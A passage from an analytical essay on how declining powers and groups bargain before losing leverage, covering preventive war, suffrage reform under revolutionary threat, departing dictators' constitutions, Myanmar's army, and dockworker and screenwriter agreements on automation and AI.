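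*Resurrecting Retrenchment*, a Belfer Center policy brief on the same research, reports that declining powers generally shifted burdens to allies, cut military spending and personnel, and kept out of military disputes. Britain's 1902 alliance with Japan, for example, shifted burdens to an ally and helped Britain bring warships home from East Asia. The two scholars later wrote a book on 16 cases, which Defense One (2018) summarized as finding that most states cut back promptly and in proportion to their decline.

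The policy brief adds that states that retrenched did markedly better than those that did not. This comparison is less convincing than the finding that retrenchment is common, because some of the advantage may come from the states' circumstances. A state with friendly neighbours and reliable allies can cut back safely and is also more likely to prosper.

Retrenchment is good evidence against the view that declining powers have little choice but to fight. It is weaker evidence against the bargaining theory, because it doesn't predict war in most of these cases. Suppose a rising state produces 30% of the two states' combined output, its chance of winning a war equals that share, and its economy outgrows its rival's by 5% a year. Its chance of winning rises by only about one percentage point in the first year.

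If the discount factor δ is 0.95 and war destroys a fifth of all benefits, a declining state does better by fighting than by waiting only if its rival's chance of winning rises by at least about three percentage points in a year, even when the rival keeps all the gains from peace. The rival's economy would have to outgrow the declining state's by about 14% a year to produce that shift. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, describe large and rapid economic shifts as exceedingly rare.

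### Britain and France in the 1930s

German rearmament was much faster. Germany walked out of disarmament talks in 1933, announced conscription in 1935 and sent troops into the demilitarized Rhineland in March 1936. France had the strongest motive to stop it, but its leaders would not act without Britain. Their commanders overestimated the German forces and told them a response would require a large mobilization. People in both countries also remembered the losses of the First World War and dreaded bombing, and many in Britain felt the peace terms of 1919 had been too harsh to fight for.

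In *Wishful Thinking or Buying Time*, Ripsman and Levy (2008) argue that British leaders understood the Nazi threat and did not expect concessions to prevent a war. By 1936 they believed that Germany was already ahead and that British rearmament would reverse the balance by the end of the decade. If so, Britain had passed the point at which a declining power should strike early, and it had a reason to postpone the fight because it expected to be stronger later.

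For that reason, a state might be willing to concede everything for a time. Suppose its chance of winning a war is 40% now and will be 60% in four years, with the same δ and cost of war as before. Fighting now is worth 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 units a year. Fighting in four years is worth 0.39 in today's terms, even if the state receives nothing in the meantime. But if its rival arms just as quickly and the chance stays at 40%, waiting is better than fighting now only as long as the state keeps more than 0.32 units a year.

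Concessions meant to give a state time to recover can also slow that recovery. Powell cites Czechoslovakia at the Munich conference of 1938 as an example of bargaining over something that affects future power. Czechoslovakia lost its border fortifications in the settlement, and Germany seized the rest of the country's arms and factories the following March. Britain had much better air defences in 1940 than in 1938, but Germany was also stronger, and France fell in six weeks.

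Powell's account of the same events puts more weight on doubt about what would satisfy Hitler, whereas Ripsman and Levy emphasize buying time. Different members of the government may well have had different reasons. Neville Chamberlain, the prime minister, spoke after Munich as though he hoped for a lasting peace. That is hard to reconcile with a pure strategy of delay, but a leader playing for time has good reason not to say so. Levy also mentions Scott Silverstone's explanation that British leaders in 1936 did not think a war would solve the German problem, since Germany had already lost one war and recovered.

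### Eisenhower's letter of 1953

The Soviet Union tested its first thermonuclear device in August 1953. The United States still had many more nuclear weapons and bombers, but its leaders could see that within some years the Soviet Union would be able to devastate American cities. On 8 September President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, about what this would mean.

Eisenhower thought the United States would always have to be ready to inflict greater losses on an enemy than the enemy could inflict on it. If it had to stay that ready indefinitely, he wrote, the cost would drive it either to war or to some form of dictatorship. The government might then have to ask whether its duty to future generations required it to "initiate war at the most propitious moment that we could designate".

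Eisenhower worried partly about losing power and partly about the cost of staying safe. Powell later showed that this cost can cause a war even if the balance of power never changes. Eisenhower was also still trying to learn how fast the balance was changing. In the *Atomic Energy Commission Memorandum to President Eisenhower on Soviet Thermonuclear Capabilities* (1953), dated nine days after the letter, the commission's chairman, Lewis Strauss, answered his questions about the Soviet programme.

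Eisenhower did not start a war. His "New Look" defence policy relied more on nuclear weapons and less on large armies, partly to make long-term deterrence affordable. At a press conference in August 1954 he dismissed preventive war, asking how a war could be called preventive if it left cities in ruins and thousands of people dead. He also doubted that winning would settle anything worth the destruction, and told senior officers that year that victory would leave them with a devastated, ungoverned region stretching from the Elbe to Vladivostok.

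The shift he feared was also less damaging than a loss of power usually is. The United States was losing its safety from attack but keeping its ability to do enormous harm. Suppose war between two large arsenals would destroy 80% of all benefits and each side has an even chance of winning. The Soviet Union could then expect only 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 of the benefits from fighting, so it could credibly promise to leave the United States as much as 0.9. The United States would not necessarily get that much, but it had less reason to fear the later bargain than a state about to become harmless.

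### Why a shortage of wars does not refute the theory

In 1994 the American government prepared plans to bomb North Korea's nuclear complex at Yongbyon. It held back partly because North Korean artillery could have hit Seoul. That October, North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and the promise of new reactors. A count of preventive wars records nothing for 1994, yet the possibility of an attack may have helped to produce the concession. (The freeze did not last, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006.)

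The fear of attack can stop an arms programme before it starts, as Debs and Monteiro argue in *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War*. If the theory is right, this should happen often. Someone who looked only at actual attacks, such as the 2003 invasion of Iraq, might miss the programmes that fear prevented and conclude that leaders misjudge threats.

Suppose there are 100 pairs of states in which one could gain a lot of power quickly. If declining states are ready to attack to prevent this, perhaps 60 of their rivals give up trying to gain power, 30 offer enough compensation to avoid a war, and 10 end up fighting. If declining states never attack because they are losing power, 10 pairs might fight over something else while the other 90 rising states gain power freely. Both cases produce 10 wars, so to tell them apart, one has to check whether the rising states in the 90 peaceful pairs held back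 or offered compensation.

This makes the theory harder to test, because it could be used to explain away every case of peace. But the evidence would count against the theory if declining states often foresaw a large and rapid shift, could have stopped it with moderate losses, received nothing in return and still did not act. The most informative cases would be shifts that the rising state did not choose, such as those caused by an oil discovery or the collapse of its rival's ally, because the rising state could not have avoided them out of fear of attack. Records of private discussions in the rising state would also help if they showed leaders slowing its rise because they expected an attack.

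The theory has difficulty explaining why the United States did not attack the Soviet Union before the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949. American leaders knew that a Soviet bomb would greatly change the balance of power, and the Soviet Union neither gave up its programme nor made concessions in order to continue it. The theory can account for American restraint only through the costs of war and the timing of the test. The United States had only a few dozen bombs as late as 1948, so a war would have been long and bloody. In July 1949 the Central Intelligence Agency thought the most probable date for a Soviet bomb was mid-1953, but the test came the next month.

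Experiments avoid much of the problem because the experimenter sets the size of the shift. In the Nanjing experiment, a larger shift led to more fighting, but the difference was smaller than the theory predicts. Together with Bell and Johnson's result, this suggests that expected decline makes conflict more likely, but not that a typical declining state will fight.

### Which reasons apply to a public

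The personal risk of acting is at least as strong a reason for a public to hold back. A government that decides on war can conscript soldiers and tax everyone to pay for it, but a public has to rely on people who choose to risk their jobs or safety.

Publics losing power, like declining states, also face doubt about the shift. Governments with intelligence agencies have misjudged a rival's progress by years, and a public usually knows less about what its rulers or employers are planning.

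The case for buying time is much weaker for a public. Britain could delay because it expected its own factories to change the balance. A public might do something similar by building unions, parties or strike funds, but only if its organization grows faster than its leverage shrinks. If employers need its work less each year, or the army is becoming easier to keep loyal, delay leaves it worse off. A public also cannot retrench as a great power can. Britain could give up distant commitments and remain rich and well defended, but people who depend on wages cannot do without an income.

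Groups within a public may be reluctant to act alone, much as France was reluctant to act without Britain. Each group of workers may wait for another to strike first, which may leave them all worse off. Outside allies, such as sympathetic members of the elite or foreign governments, can help, but they may lose interest as the public becomes less useful to them.

Public opinion affects preventive wars differently from strikes and uprisings. *Domestic Structure and Preventive War* argued that only non-democratic states fight preventive wars, and reluctant voters can restrain an elected government. In a strike or an uprising, the reluctant people are the ones who would have to take part, so their doubts directly reduce the public's strength as well as its willingness to use it.

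Eisenhower's doubt about what victory would achieve applies especially here. A successful strike may leave the cause of the decline in place, just as defeating Germany in 1918 did not stop it from becoming a threat again. But Eisenhower could wait partly because the United States would still be able to do great harm after the balance of power had shifted, whereas a public whose strikes will no longer hurt anyone lacks that protection.

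## Tests of the theory on the extension of the vote (2014–2021)

Acemoglu and Robinson's historical cases show that frightened politicians sometimes extended the vote. To test whether fear was the reason, researchers must measure the danger of revolution separately from its results. This is difficult because a well-timed concession prevents the revolution that would have proved the danger real.

One way to measure the threat of revolution is to count riots and strikes. Przeworski (2009) did this worldwide in *Conquered or Granted?* and concluded that elites gave poorer men the vote in response to revolutionary threats, whereas women won it largely because parties were competing for votes. But domestic unrest may increase because people expect reform, or a reform movement may cause both the unrest and the reform. Later researchers therefore looked for changes in the threat that had little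 to do with local politics.

### Revolutions in neighbouring countries

Aidt and Jensen (2014), in *Workers of the World, Unite!*, tested the theory using revolutions abroad. In their model, neither the elite nor the public knows whether a revolution could succeed at home, but both can learn from a revolt in a neighbouring country with similar conditions. Suppose people in both countries think there is a 20% chance that conditions are ripe, and local news in one of them raises this to 40%. People there revolt, and under ripe conditions a revolt succeeds half the time. If it succeeds, the neighbours know that conditions are ripe, and their elite has to extend the vote or use force to prevent a revolt. If it fails, the neighbours still put the chance at 25%, up from 20%, because they infer that the rebels had encouraging news.

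Aidt and Jensen recorded what share of men could vote in 12 Western European countries between 1820 and 1938, along with 16 major revolutionary events, including those of 1830, 1848 and 1917. An extra event elsewhere in Europe went with a rise of almost two percentage points in the share of men who could vote, and with 75% higher odds of a suffrage reform that year. If a country normally had a 3% chance of reform in any year, this would raise it to about 5%. (They also give a long-run effect of around 30 points, but in this kind of model that would take an extra revolution every year. The effect of a single one fades.)

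Nearby revolutions seem to have mattered more. By one estimate, a revolution added 2.8 points at a distance of 300 km, 1.5 at 1,000 km and nothing at 1,800 km. The effect was also weaker in more unequal countries, where elites had more to fear from poorer voters. It was smaller but still positive in a broader sample of up to 21 countries.

The main weakness is that revolutions came in waves, so fear of revolution is hard to separate from anything else that spread across Europe in the same year, such as liberal ideas or an economic crisis. Differences between years and fixed differences between countries together account for 87% of the variation in the measure of threat that gives more weight to nearby events, and 98% in the unweighted one. The main results allow for shocks common to each two-year period. When Aidt and Jensen allowed for a separate shock every year, the estimate was only slightly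 smaller but was significant only at the 10% level. The evidence was stronger when they used the previous year's revolutions.

Their count also includes revolutions that failed, as most of the 1848 revolutions eventually did. In their model, a failed revolution leads to imitation abroad rather than reform, so the evidence fits the general idea better than it fits the model.

The study also does not establish why elites extended the vote instead of paying the public. Aidt and Jensen deliberately left payments out of their model, although they acknowledged that the choice between payments and the vote is vital for understanding the vote as a commitment. Their results therefore support the claim that threats lead to wider voting rights, but not the claim that elites extended the vote because nobody would have believed a promise of payments.

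### Riots and the British election of 1831

In March 1831 the House of Commons approved a bill to reform Parliament by 302 votes to 301. Earl Grey, whose Whig party supported reform, wanted a larger majority and called an election, which became in effect a referendum on the bill. Since the previous election, in 1830, landless farm workers had rioted across much of southern England, burning haystacks and smashing threshing machines. These were the Swing riots, named after the mythical Captain Swing, whose signature appeared on threatening letters.

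Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, mapped 2,818 of these riots and counted those within 10 km of each of the 244 English constituencies. They asked whether constituencies with more riots nearby had moved further towards the Whigs and their Radical allies, allowing for earlier support and local conditions.

Each additional riot nearby was associated with a rise of 0.47 percentage points in the share of a constituency's seats won by reformers. The average constituency had 9.5 riots nearby, so riots would account for about 4.5 points of the national rise in reformers' share, from 42.9% to 56.6%. Aidt and Franck describe this as about half the rise, but a third seems closer on these figures.

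Other methods gave larger effects. A comparison of constituencies that had more than one riot nearby with similar ones that had one or none found a difference of about 14 points. Another method used travel time from Sevenoaks, a village in Kent from which the riots spread along the roads, because it predicts where riots happened and should otherwise have had little effect on politics. It gave about 2.5 points per riot, which would imply that reformers would have lost ground without the riots. This estimate is the least secure, because travel time becomes a weak predictor of riots once latitude and longitude are taken into account.

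Several checks support the view that the riots had some real effect on the vote in 1831. The riots do not predict how the same places voted in 1826, 1830 or 1835, and riots 50 to 75 km away had no clear effect in 1831. Voters seem to have reacted to violence they had seen or heard about locally.

However, the farm labourers who had rioted did not get the vote when the 1832 Act raised the electorate from 2–3% of the English population to 4–6%. Aidt and Franck think that existing voters wanted to satisfy middle-class reformers who might otherwise have led the rural poor in a revolution. The theory assumes that the public is a single actor, but if Aidt and Franck are right, an elite may need to satisfy only those who could organize everyone else, and can leave out the people whose unrest frightened it.

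The election was also only one of five points at which the bill could have failed, and the Whig leaders had favoured reform before the riots began. Aidt and Franck conclude that without the riots Parliament would almost certainly have been reformed eventually, but not in 1832. *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?* (2019), their later study of the one-vote majority in March 1831, finds that peaceful agitation and mass support for reform played an important role, and that violent unrest had some influence on members of Parliament if it was urban but not if it was rural.

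Cox, Fresh and Saiegh (2021), in *The Political Economy of Suffrage Reform*, argue instead that the Whigs wanted the Act to bring the executive under Parliament's control so that the state could safely be given more power to repress. Heavy spending on professional police followed almost at once. Both accounts could be partly true, since voters frightened by riots might have wanted both reform and a stronger police force. But if the police made later riots less dangerous, the reform reduced the leverage of everyone it left without a vote.

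Representation may have strengthened those who gained it. Aidt and Leon-Ablan found in *Can Democratic Reforms Promote Political Activism?* that places sent more petitions after gaining representation in 1832, partly because civil society became better organized, and fewer after losing it.

### Russia's local assemblies

In the European and British studies, a greater threat led to more political rights, but the Russian evidence appears to show the opposite. In 1864, three years after abolishing serfdom, the tsar's government created elected local assemblies that could levy taxes and run schools, clinics and roads. The numbers of seats held by peasants, landowners and townspeople varied by district.

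Castañeda Dower, Finkel and colleagues (2018), in *Collective Action and Representation in Autocracies*, found that peasants received less representation where peasant unrest had been more frequent in the previous decade. Acemoglu and Robinson's theory predicts this pattern, for the same reason it predicts that an elite facing well-organized workers will avoid giving them the vote. Many other theories of institutional change would predict that more unrest would win peasants more seats.

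The results are compatible because they concern different aspects of the threat. A revolution in a neighboring country or a wave of riots increases the immediate threat, so the elite has to offer something. The Russian study concerns how often the threat is likely to return, which affects what the elite has to offer.

Records of unrest are incomplete, and unrest may have had causes that also affected the allocation of seats. The researchers therefore predicted unrest from two older conditions: how common serfdom had been in a district and how religiously divided the district was. This works only if neither condition affected peasant representation except through unrest. Serfdom is the more doubtful of the two, since districts where it had been common may also have had more powerful landowners, who would have wanted the seats for themselves. Officials may also have been reluctant to give seats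 to peasants they considered unruly.

The later evidence is a bigger problem for the theory. If seats guaranteed benefits that the authorities could not credibly promise, districts with more peasant seats should have treated peasants better in later quiet years. But Castañeda Dower and colleagues found that redistribution in the following years did not fit the commitment mechanism. The government may have had other reasons for allocating seats in the way the theory predicts.

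### The correction and the reply

Acemoglu and Robinson corrected the prediction itself in 2018. Their original paper held that if payments are not enough to prevent a revolt, the elite extends the vote as soon as the public threatens one. The correction allows for people who accept a payment now because they expect to win the vote later.

In the earlier numerical example, where a threat of revolt arises one year in ten (q = 0.1), payments alone are worth 52.9 units a year to the public, a revolt is worth 60, and the vote is worth 70. If the public is certain to get the vote at the next threat, taking one payment now and waiting is worth about 64 units a year. That is more than a revolt is worth, so the elite can delay extending the vote. It cannot delay every time, because the public would then expect only the payments, which are worth less than a revolt, and would revolt.

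So the elite can neither always extend the vote nor always refuse it. In the corrected version, it extends the vote at some threats and offers only money at others, and the public sometimes revolts when offered money. In the example, this happens when q is between about 0.04 and 0.47. Below 0.04, the next threat is too far away to be worth waiting for, and the original result holds.

The correction makes the link between frequent threats and political rights less clear. As threats become more frequent, the elite is less likely to give way to any one of them, but the public has more chances to win the vote. With q = 0.02, the elite extends the vote in about 2% of years, and with q = 0.1, in nearly 4%. A public that can threaten the elite more often could therefore win the vote sooner.

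The Russian team's reply, *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020), dropped the assumption that the elite must grant everything or nothing. The tsar's government could give peasants more seats or fewer. Suppose the elite in the example can guarantee the public part of the 20 units a year that the public would take with the full vote. The elite then offers just enough to match what the public would expect to get from a revolt. The public no longer has a much better offer to wait for, so it will not accept a delay.

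| Chance of a threat in any later year (q) | All or nothing: chance that the elite extends the vote at a given threat | By degrees: share of the full vote's benefits guaranteed in quiet years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 47% |
| 0.1 | 37% | 42% |
| 0.3 | 6% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% |

In the last column, more frequent threats always mean less representation, which matches the Russian data. Rulers still have to offer lasting power to a public with its last chance to revolt, but perhaps only about half as much as the original model implied.

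### Transitions that rulers did not choose

In all these models, elites choose to share power because the alternatives are worse. Daniel Treisman's *Democracy by Mistake* (2020) examined democratizations since 1800 and found that deliberate choice could explain at most about a third of them. In the other two-thirds, rulers had been trying to keep power and made errors that weakened them. They called elections or started wars that they lost, ignored unrest until it overthrew them, began limited reforms and lost control of them, or picked a successor who turned out to be a democrat. Argentina's military rulers, for example, invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, lost the war to Britain and gave up power the following year.

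This seriously challenges the idea that democracy usually begins as a calculated concession. It is less of a challenge to the idea that a public's strength matters, because when a ruler ignores unrest and falls, the public has still brought him down. Some apparent errors may also have been reasonable gambles. In Aidt and Jensen's model, an elite does better to risk a 20% chance of losing everything than to accept a democracy that would take 30% of what it has. The one elite in five that is overthrown will still seem to have made a mistake. To tell a mistake from bad luck, historians have to judge what the ruler could have known, and they can easily disagree about that.

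If Treisman is right, a public may gain power through its rulers' mistakes even if it could not have demanded that power. But a ruler who loses an election can ignore the result if nobody can make him leave, so a public without leverage would probably benefit from such mistakes less often.

### What the tests show about a fading threat

None of these studies isolates a public that knew it was about to lose its leverage for good. The Russian districts differed in how often peasants had rebelled, not in whether they could ever rebel again. Europe's labour movements were mostly growing between 1820 and 1938, so elites had reason to expect stronger demands later. Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* describes related work on sub-Saharan Africa from 1990 to 2007 that also links the threat of revolution to democratic change. That work,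 too, tests whether a threat brings reform, not what happens after the threat has gone for good.

The studies also provide more evidence on winning political rights than on keeping them, which is the harder problem for a public in permanent decline. When Aidt and Jensen left out extensions of the vote that were followed by a contraction within ten years, the estimated effect of revolutions abroad was smaller but still clear, so some of the concessions made under threat were short-lived. In Russia, an 1890 law reduced the peasants' share of the assembly seats.

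Voting rights may have limited effects even when they last. *Democratization and the Size of Government*, which covers Western Europe from 1820 to 1913, found that wider voting rights were associated with higher government spending per person. The link with tax revenue was less straightforward and may not have been causal, and countries differed widely.

A permanent decline in the public's power could also make repression more attractive to the elite, but these tests could not show this. In the numerical example, the full vote costs the elite 20 units a year, or 400 in total. If the public will threaten revolt again in one year out of ten, the elite has to repress it each time, so repression is cheaper than the vote only if each round costs less than about 138 units. If this is the public's last chance, the elite has to repress it only once, so repression is cheaper at any cost below 400.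 The theory predicts that a public in this position will demand more, but the elite also has more reason to repress it.

The Swing rioters may be the closest example in these studies of a public that acted while it was losing power. Machines were taking over hand threshing, which had given farm labourers much of their winter work. The labourers rioted while they could still do a lot of damage, and they probably helped bring about a major reform. But the government sent troops against them, and most farm labourers did not get the vote until 1884.

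## Declining groups that secured terms before losing power

The Swing rioters had nobody to bargain for them. Other declining groups did better by using the power they still had to get terms meant to outlast it. These groups include dictators preparing to leave office, parties expecting to lose elections and dockworkers about to be replaced by machines.

### Courts as insurance

A party that may lose the next election has a reason to limit the winner's power. In *Judicial Review in New Democracies* (2003), a study of Taiwan, South Korea and Mongolia, the legal scholar Tom Ginsburg argued that politicians create strong constitutional courts partly as insurance against losing power.

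Suppose that without a court, a party gains 100 units from holding office and loses 40 if it is defeated, because the winner will prosecute its leaders and seize its property. With a strong court, it gains only 85 units from holding office but loses nothing if it is defeated. A party with an even chance of winning expects 42.5 units with the court and 30 without it. A party with an 80% chance expects 68 with the court and 72 without it, so it would rather not have one.

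Ginsburg therefore expected courts to be more powerful where politicians were less sure who would win the next election. In *Economic Analysis and the Design of Constitutional Courts*, he tested this in Eastern Europe by comparing each court's design with the strength of the largest party in the legislature. The test is rough because a party's current strength may differ from what it expects after the next election.

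The insurance account explains why likely losers want a court, but it explains less well why winners obey one. A winner that may lose later has a reason to keep the court strong, but this reason disappears if its opponents will never return to power. *Judges and Politicians* also argues that competition reduces judicial independence in regimes that are neither consolidated democracies nor consolidated dictatorships, because weak governments need obedient courts more than strong governments do. A court is therefore better insurance for a party that expects to return to office than for a group in permanent decline.

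### Constitutions written on the way out

Dictators who give up power often try to write the rules for their successors. Albertus and Menaldo, in *Authoritarianism and the Elite Origins of Democracy* (2018), counted 122 transitions to democracy between 1800 and 2006. In 80 of them, the new democracy inherited a constitution written under the dictatorship. Such constitutions may reserve seats for the army, draw electoral districts to favour the old elite, protect its property or forbid the prosecution of its members. They often require a large majority for any change. (The count depends on definitions. An earlier one by the same scholars found 39 such cases among 80 transitions since 1945.)

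Albertus and Menaldo (2014), in *Dealing with Dictators*, discuss Barbara Geddes's objection that nobody can enforce such pacts once the transition is over. They compare it to Fearon's 1998 argument that a minority expecting to lose power may do better to fight for autonomy immediately than to accept constitutional guarantees.

In their book, Albertus and Menaldo give several reasons why the deals often hold. Opponents of the constitution may agree that it is unfair but disagree about what should replace it. A government that ignores one part of the law may frighten groups that rely on other parts. The old elite can use its guaranteed seats and wealth to win further advantages. A clear violation of the constitution also gives members of the elite a signal to act together, if necessary in a coup.

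Democratic governments later annulled 26 of the 80 constitutions, and 36 were never amended under democracy. But a constitution can escape annulment because the democracy collapsed, as happened repeatedly in Argentina. The protection also tends to fade, since most major reforms came after the leading members of the old regime had died. That may be enough for a dictator who wants to live out his life safely at home, but a public needs terms that will also protect its children.

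Departing dictators seem to have benefited from securing terms. New democracies severely punished 19 of 113 leaders who were the last to hold power before the transition, and Albertus and Menaldo estimate that punishment was 25% less likely under a constitution inherited from the old regime. They also report that leaders with such constitutions lived 5.1% longer after leaving office, but their estimate is 0.512 on a logarithmic scale, which implies about two-thirds longer. A constitution alone probably doesn't explain so large a difference, since dictators strong enough to impose one may have been safer anyway.

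The data on punishment cover only the first year after a leader loses office. Chun Doo-hwan, South Korea's last military dictator, left power in 1988, and a court sentenced him to death in 1996. The government commuted the sentence the next year. He lived on in a mansion in Seoul and repaid about a quarter of the $200 million in bribes that a court ordered him to return.

### Myanmar's army

Myanmar's army, which had ruled since 1962, announced a plan in 2003 for what it called "discipline-flourishing democracy". The army's constitution, approved in a stage-managed referendum in 2008, gave it a quarter of the seats in parliament. Amendments needed the support of more than three-quarters of the members, so the army could veto them. It also kept control of the ministries of defence, home affairs and border affairs. Another clause barred people with foreign spouses or children from the presidency,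 which excluded the opposition leader, Aung San Suu Kyi.

In *A Theory of Elite-Initiated Democratization, Illustrated With the Case of Myanmar*, Fearon and Francois (2026) use this case to study the opposite problem from the one in Acemoglu and Robinson's original model. In Myanmar, the public's representatives are the side gaining power, and they cannot commit to treating the army leniently once they control the government.

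In their first model, the army keeps all the benefits of power while it rules, but each year it risks a revolution that would leave it with nothing. Suppose the benefits are worth 1 unit a year, the discount factor δ is 0.95, the yearly risk of revolution is 5% and a revolution would permanently destroy a fifth of the benefits. Continued dictatorship is then worth about 9.7 units to the army, compared with 20 if it could keep all the benefits forever. If democracy removed the risk of revolution, both sides would gain from any permanent division that gave the army between about 0.49 and 0.59 units a year.

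But once the army has left office, it is less likely to succeed in a coup than it would have been to hold on to power. Suppose this reduces the value of its position by a fifth, to 7.8 units. The elected government then needs to leave the army only about 0.39 a year to prevent a coup. The army foresees this and never gives up power. Fearon and Francois show that it would refuse even if leaving office weakened it only slightly.

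A constitutional veto does not solve the problem if the new government can get around it. Aung San Suu Kyi's party, the National League for Democracy, won about three-quarters of the unreserved seats in 2015. On the advice of the lawyer Ko Ni, it created the post of State Counsellor, ranked above the president, and gave it to her. The generals thought this unconstitutional and signalled that a coup was possible, but they gave way. Ko Ni then discussed replacing the constitution altogether. A gunman murdered him at Yangon airport in January 2017, and the alleged organizer was a former lieutenant colonel.

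Fearon and Francois conclude that Myanmar's army was protected by its direct hold on offices and money. Its home affairs ministry ran local administration, and companies connected to it dominated the jade trade. One campaign group valued jade production in 2014 at $31 billion, about half of official national income, though that estimate may be too high. Officers' families and friends controlled two huge conglomerates that foreign investors could hardly avoid. An elected government could gradually cut a yearly payment to the army, but it would have to risk a fight to take over a jade mine.

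The army had reason to keep a great deal. In the example, if it expected a 3% chance each year of losing both its ability to stage a coup and its revenues, it would need about 0.76 units a year to be as well off as under dictatorship.

The written guarantees still had some effect. The governing party never declared the constitution void. In January 2020 it proposed 114 amendments to reduce the army's role, and the army's members of parliament defeated them all. This partly supports Albertus and Menaldo's emphasis on formal rules, though the government also knew that going outside those rules might provoke a coup.

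The army still staged a coup after the League won the November 2020 election by an even larger margin, including in places where many soldiers voted. On 1 February 2021, the day the new parliament was due to meet, it arrested Aung San Suu Kyi and took power. Fearon and Francois do not think her government had overreached. In their model, a clear sign that democracy is about to become secure can prompt the old elite to act while it still can, and the generals may have read the election that way. The commander, Min Aung Hlaing, was due to retire that year, so personal ambition may also have mattered.

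The power-sharing deal had lasted about ten years. After the coup, protests turned into civil war, and the army controlled less than half the country when it held elections in December 2025 and January 2026. The generals had secured unusually strong terms but still chose to fight over what they expected to lose.

### Dockworkers and machines

In the 1950s, dockworkers on the West Coast of the United States had strict rules that preserved their jobs. Crews typically included eight men in the hold and had to unpack and restack some cargo that arrived on pallets. According to Keesling's *An Analysis of the West Coast Longshoring Productivity Trends* (1979), their union, led by Harry Bridges, concluded that change was inevitable and that the government might impose it if the union resisted. In 1957 the union informally decided to let employers "buy out the property rights" that these rules had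 given its members.

Under the Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960), employers could bring in labour-saving machines, change working methods and cut the basic crew in the hold to four. In return they would pay $5 million a year for five and a half years into a fund that already held $1.5 million, making $29 million in all. The yearly payment equalled about 5% of the dockworkers' 1960 payroll.

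The fund paid for retirement and other benefits, and guaranteed a minimum number of hours' pay each week if the new methods, rather than a decline in trade, reduced the work. Benefits would shrink if the money ran short. The fund covered only men who were already fully registered. Partly registered "B men", casual workers and anyone hired later got no share.

Both sides had to make their promises believable. Employers paid into a fund that the union helped to run, and an arbitrator settled disputes. The union promised that its members would keep working during disputes, and employers could withhold up to $13,650 from the fund for each day of an illegal stoppage. Employers had tested the union's good faith for some time before signing.

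At first there was no shortage of work. Hours worked rose from 23.8 million in 1960 to 26.7 million in 1966, as trade grew. When the parties renewed the agreement that year, they dropped the pay guarantee, but employers promised another $34.5 million over five years, mainly for pensions, disability and death benefits. A man who retired at 62 after 25 years' service could receive $13,000, with deductions if he stayed on.

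Then containers spread, and by 1970 hours worked had fallen to 19.7 million. The union had given up its guarantee just before its members needed it. In July 1971 they began a strike that stopped work for 134 days, their first major strike since 1948. The settlement guaranteed 36 hours' pay a week, financed by a levy of $1 a ton on containers packed or unpacked near the ports.

| | 1960 | 1977 |
|---|---|---|
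| Cargo handled (million tons, weighted) | 19.9 | 56.5 |
| Hours worked (million) | 23.8 | 12.0 |
| Tons per hour | 0.84 | 4.70 |
| Labour cost per hour | $4.13 | $15.53 |
| Labour cost per ton | $4.94 | $3.31 |

Consumer prices roughly doubled over this period, so each hour of work became much more valuable to those who still had work. Total labour costs barely kept up with prices, while the ports handled almost three times as much cargo.

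Keesling estimated that the rise in productivity had saved about $4.1 billion in labour costs since 1960. By the same method, savings up to the end of 1971 come to about $880 million, while employers had promised roughly $64 million to the two funds. This comparison overstates the employers' gain because it leaves out the cost of ships and cranes and credits the agreement with all of the improvement. Even so, the union had sold its work rules for a fixed sum just before the savings from abolishing them grew very quickly. A payment on every ton, like the later levy, would have given its members a share of that growth.

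The dockworkers recovered because, although machines had reduced their numbers, those who remained could still disrupt shipping. By 1977, an hour's stoppage by one worker held up more than five times as much cargo as in 1960. The dockworkers also used this leverage in later negotiations. The Los Angeles Business Journal's *Shippers Hail Right to Modernize, But Gain Offset by Richer Pensions* describes a contract running to 2008 that raised the full pension from $39,900 to $63,000 a year in return for more new technology. The union then had 10,500 members. According to the trade publication AJOT, Lincoln Fairley, the union's former research director, wrote in 1979 that the dockworkers' setback had been only temporary. Fairley had helped negotiate the 1960 agreement, and his assessment leaves out people who might have become dockworkers if the jobs had still existed.

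### More recent agreements on automation and AI

About 45,000 dockworkers on the East and Gulf coasts went on strike for three days in October 2024. Employers soon offered a 62% pay rise over six years, but the two sides did not agree on automation until January 2025. The contract, which runs to September 2030, keeps an earlier ban on fully automated equipment and allows some semi-automated machines, with job protections. Unlike the 1960 agreement, it is meant to slow the workers' loss of leverage. Its weakness is that employers can seek to end the ban in 2030.

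The Writers Guild of America, a union of about 11,500 Hollywood screenwriters, went on strike for 148 days in 2023. Under the agreement that ended the strike, AI output does not count as a writer's work, studios cannot require writers to use AI, and studios must tell writers when material they give them was generated by AI. The union kept the right to argue that using scripts to train AI was unlawful.

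The next agreement took only weeks to negotiate, without a strike. It lasts four years instead of the usual three (Fortune, 2026). It keeps the 2023 protections and requires studios to give the guild written notice if they license writers' scripts for AI training (Broadcast, *More than 90% of writers' guild vote in favour of new contract*, 2026). Members approved it by 4,282 votes to 456, and it runs until 1 May 2030 (WGA, 2026).

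The 2023 strike may have helped the writers in 2026, though the studios may also have wanted a quick deal for other reasons. Neither agreement settles what happens if studios can one day make popular films with very few writers. The writers have kept their rules until 2030, when they will need enough leverage to renew them.

### What these groups had that a public usually lacks

| Group | Size | Who could sign | What it secured | Who could enforce it | How long it held |
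|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myanmar's army | A few senior generals in command of the army | The generals | Seats, a veto, ministries and sources of revenue | The army itself | About ten years, until the army ended it |
| West Coast dockworkers, 1960 | Fewer than 20,000 fully registered men | Union leaders, with members' approval | A $29 million fund and a pay guarantee | Joint trustees, arbitrators and the threat of a strike | Until 1966, when the guarantee lapsed; a new one began in 1972 |
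| East Coast dockworkers, 2025 | About 45,000 | Union leaders, with members' approval | Limits on automation | Arbitrators, courts and the threat of a strike | In force until September 2030 |
| Screenwriters, 2023 and 2026 | About 11,500 in 2023 | Guild leaders, with members' approval | Limits on how studios use AI | Arbitrators, courts and the threat of a strike | Renewed in 2026; in force until May 2030 |

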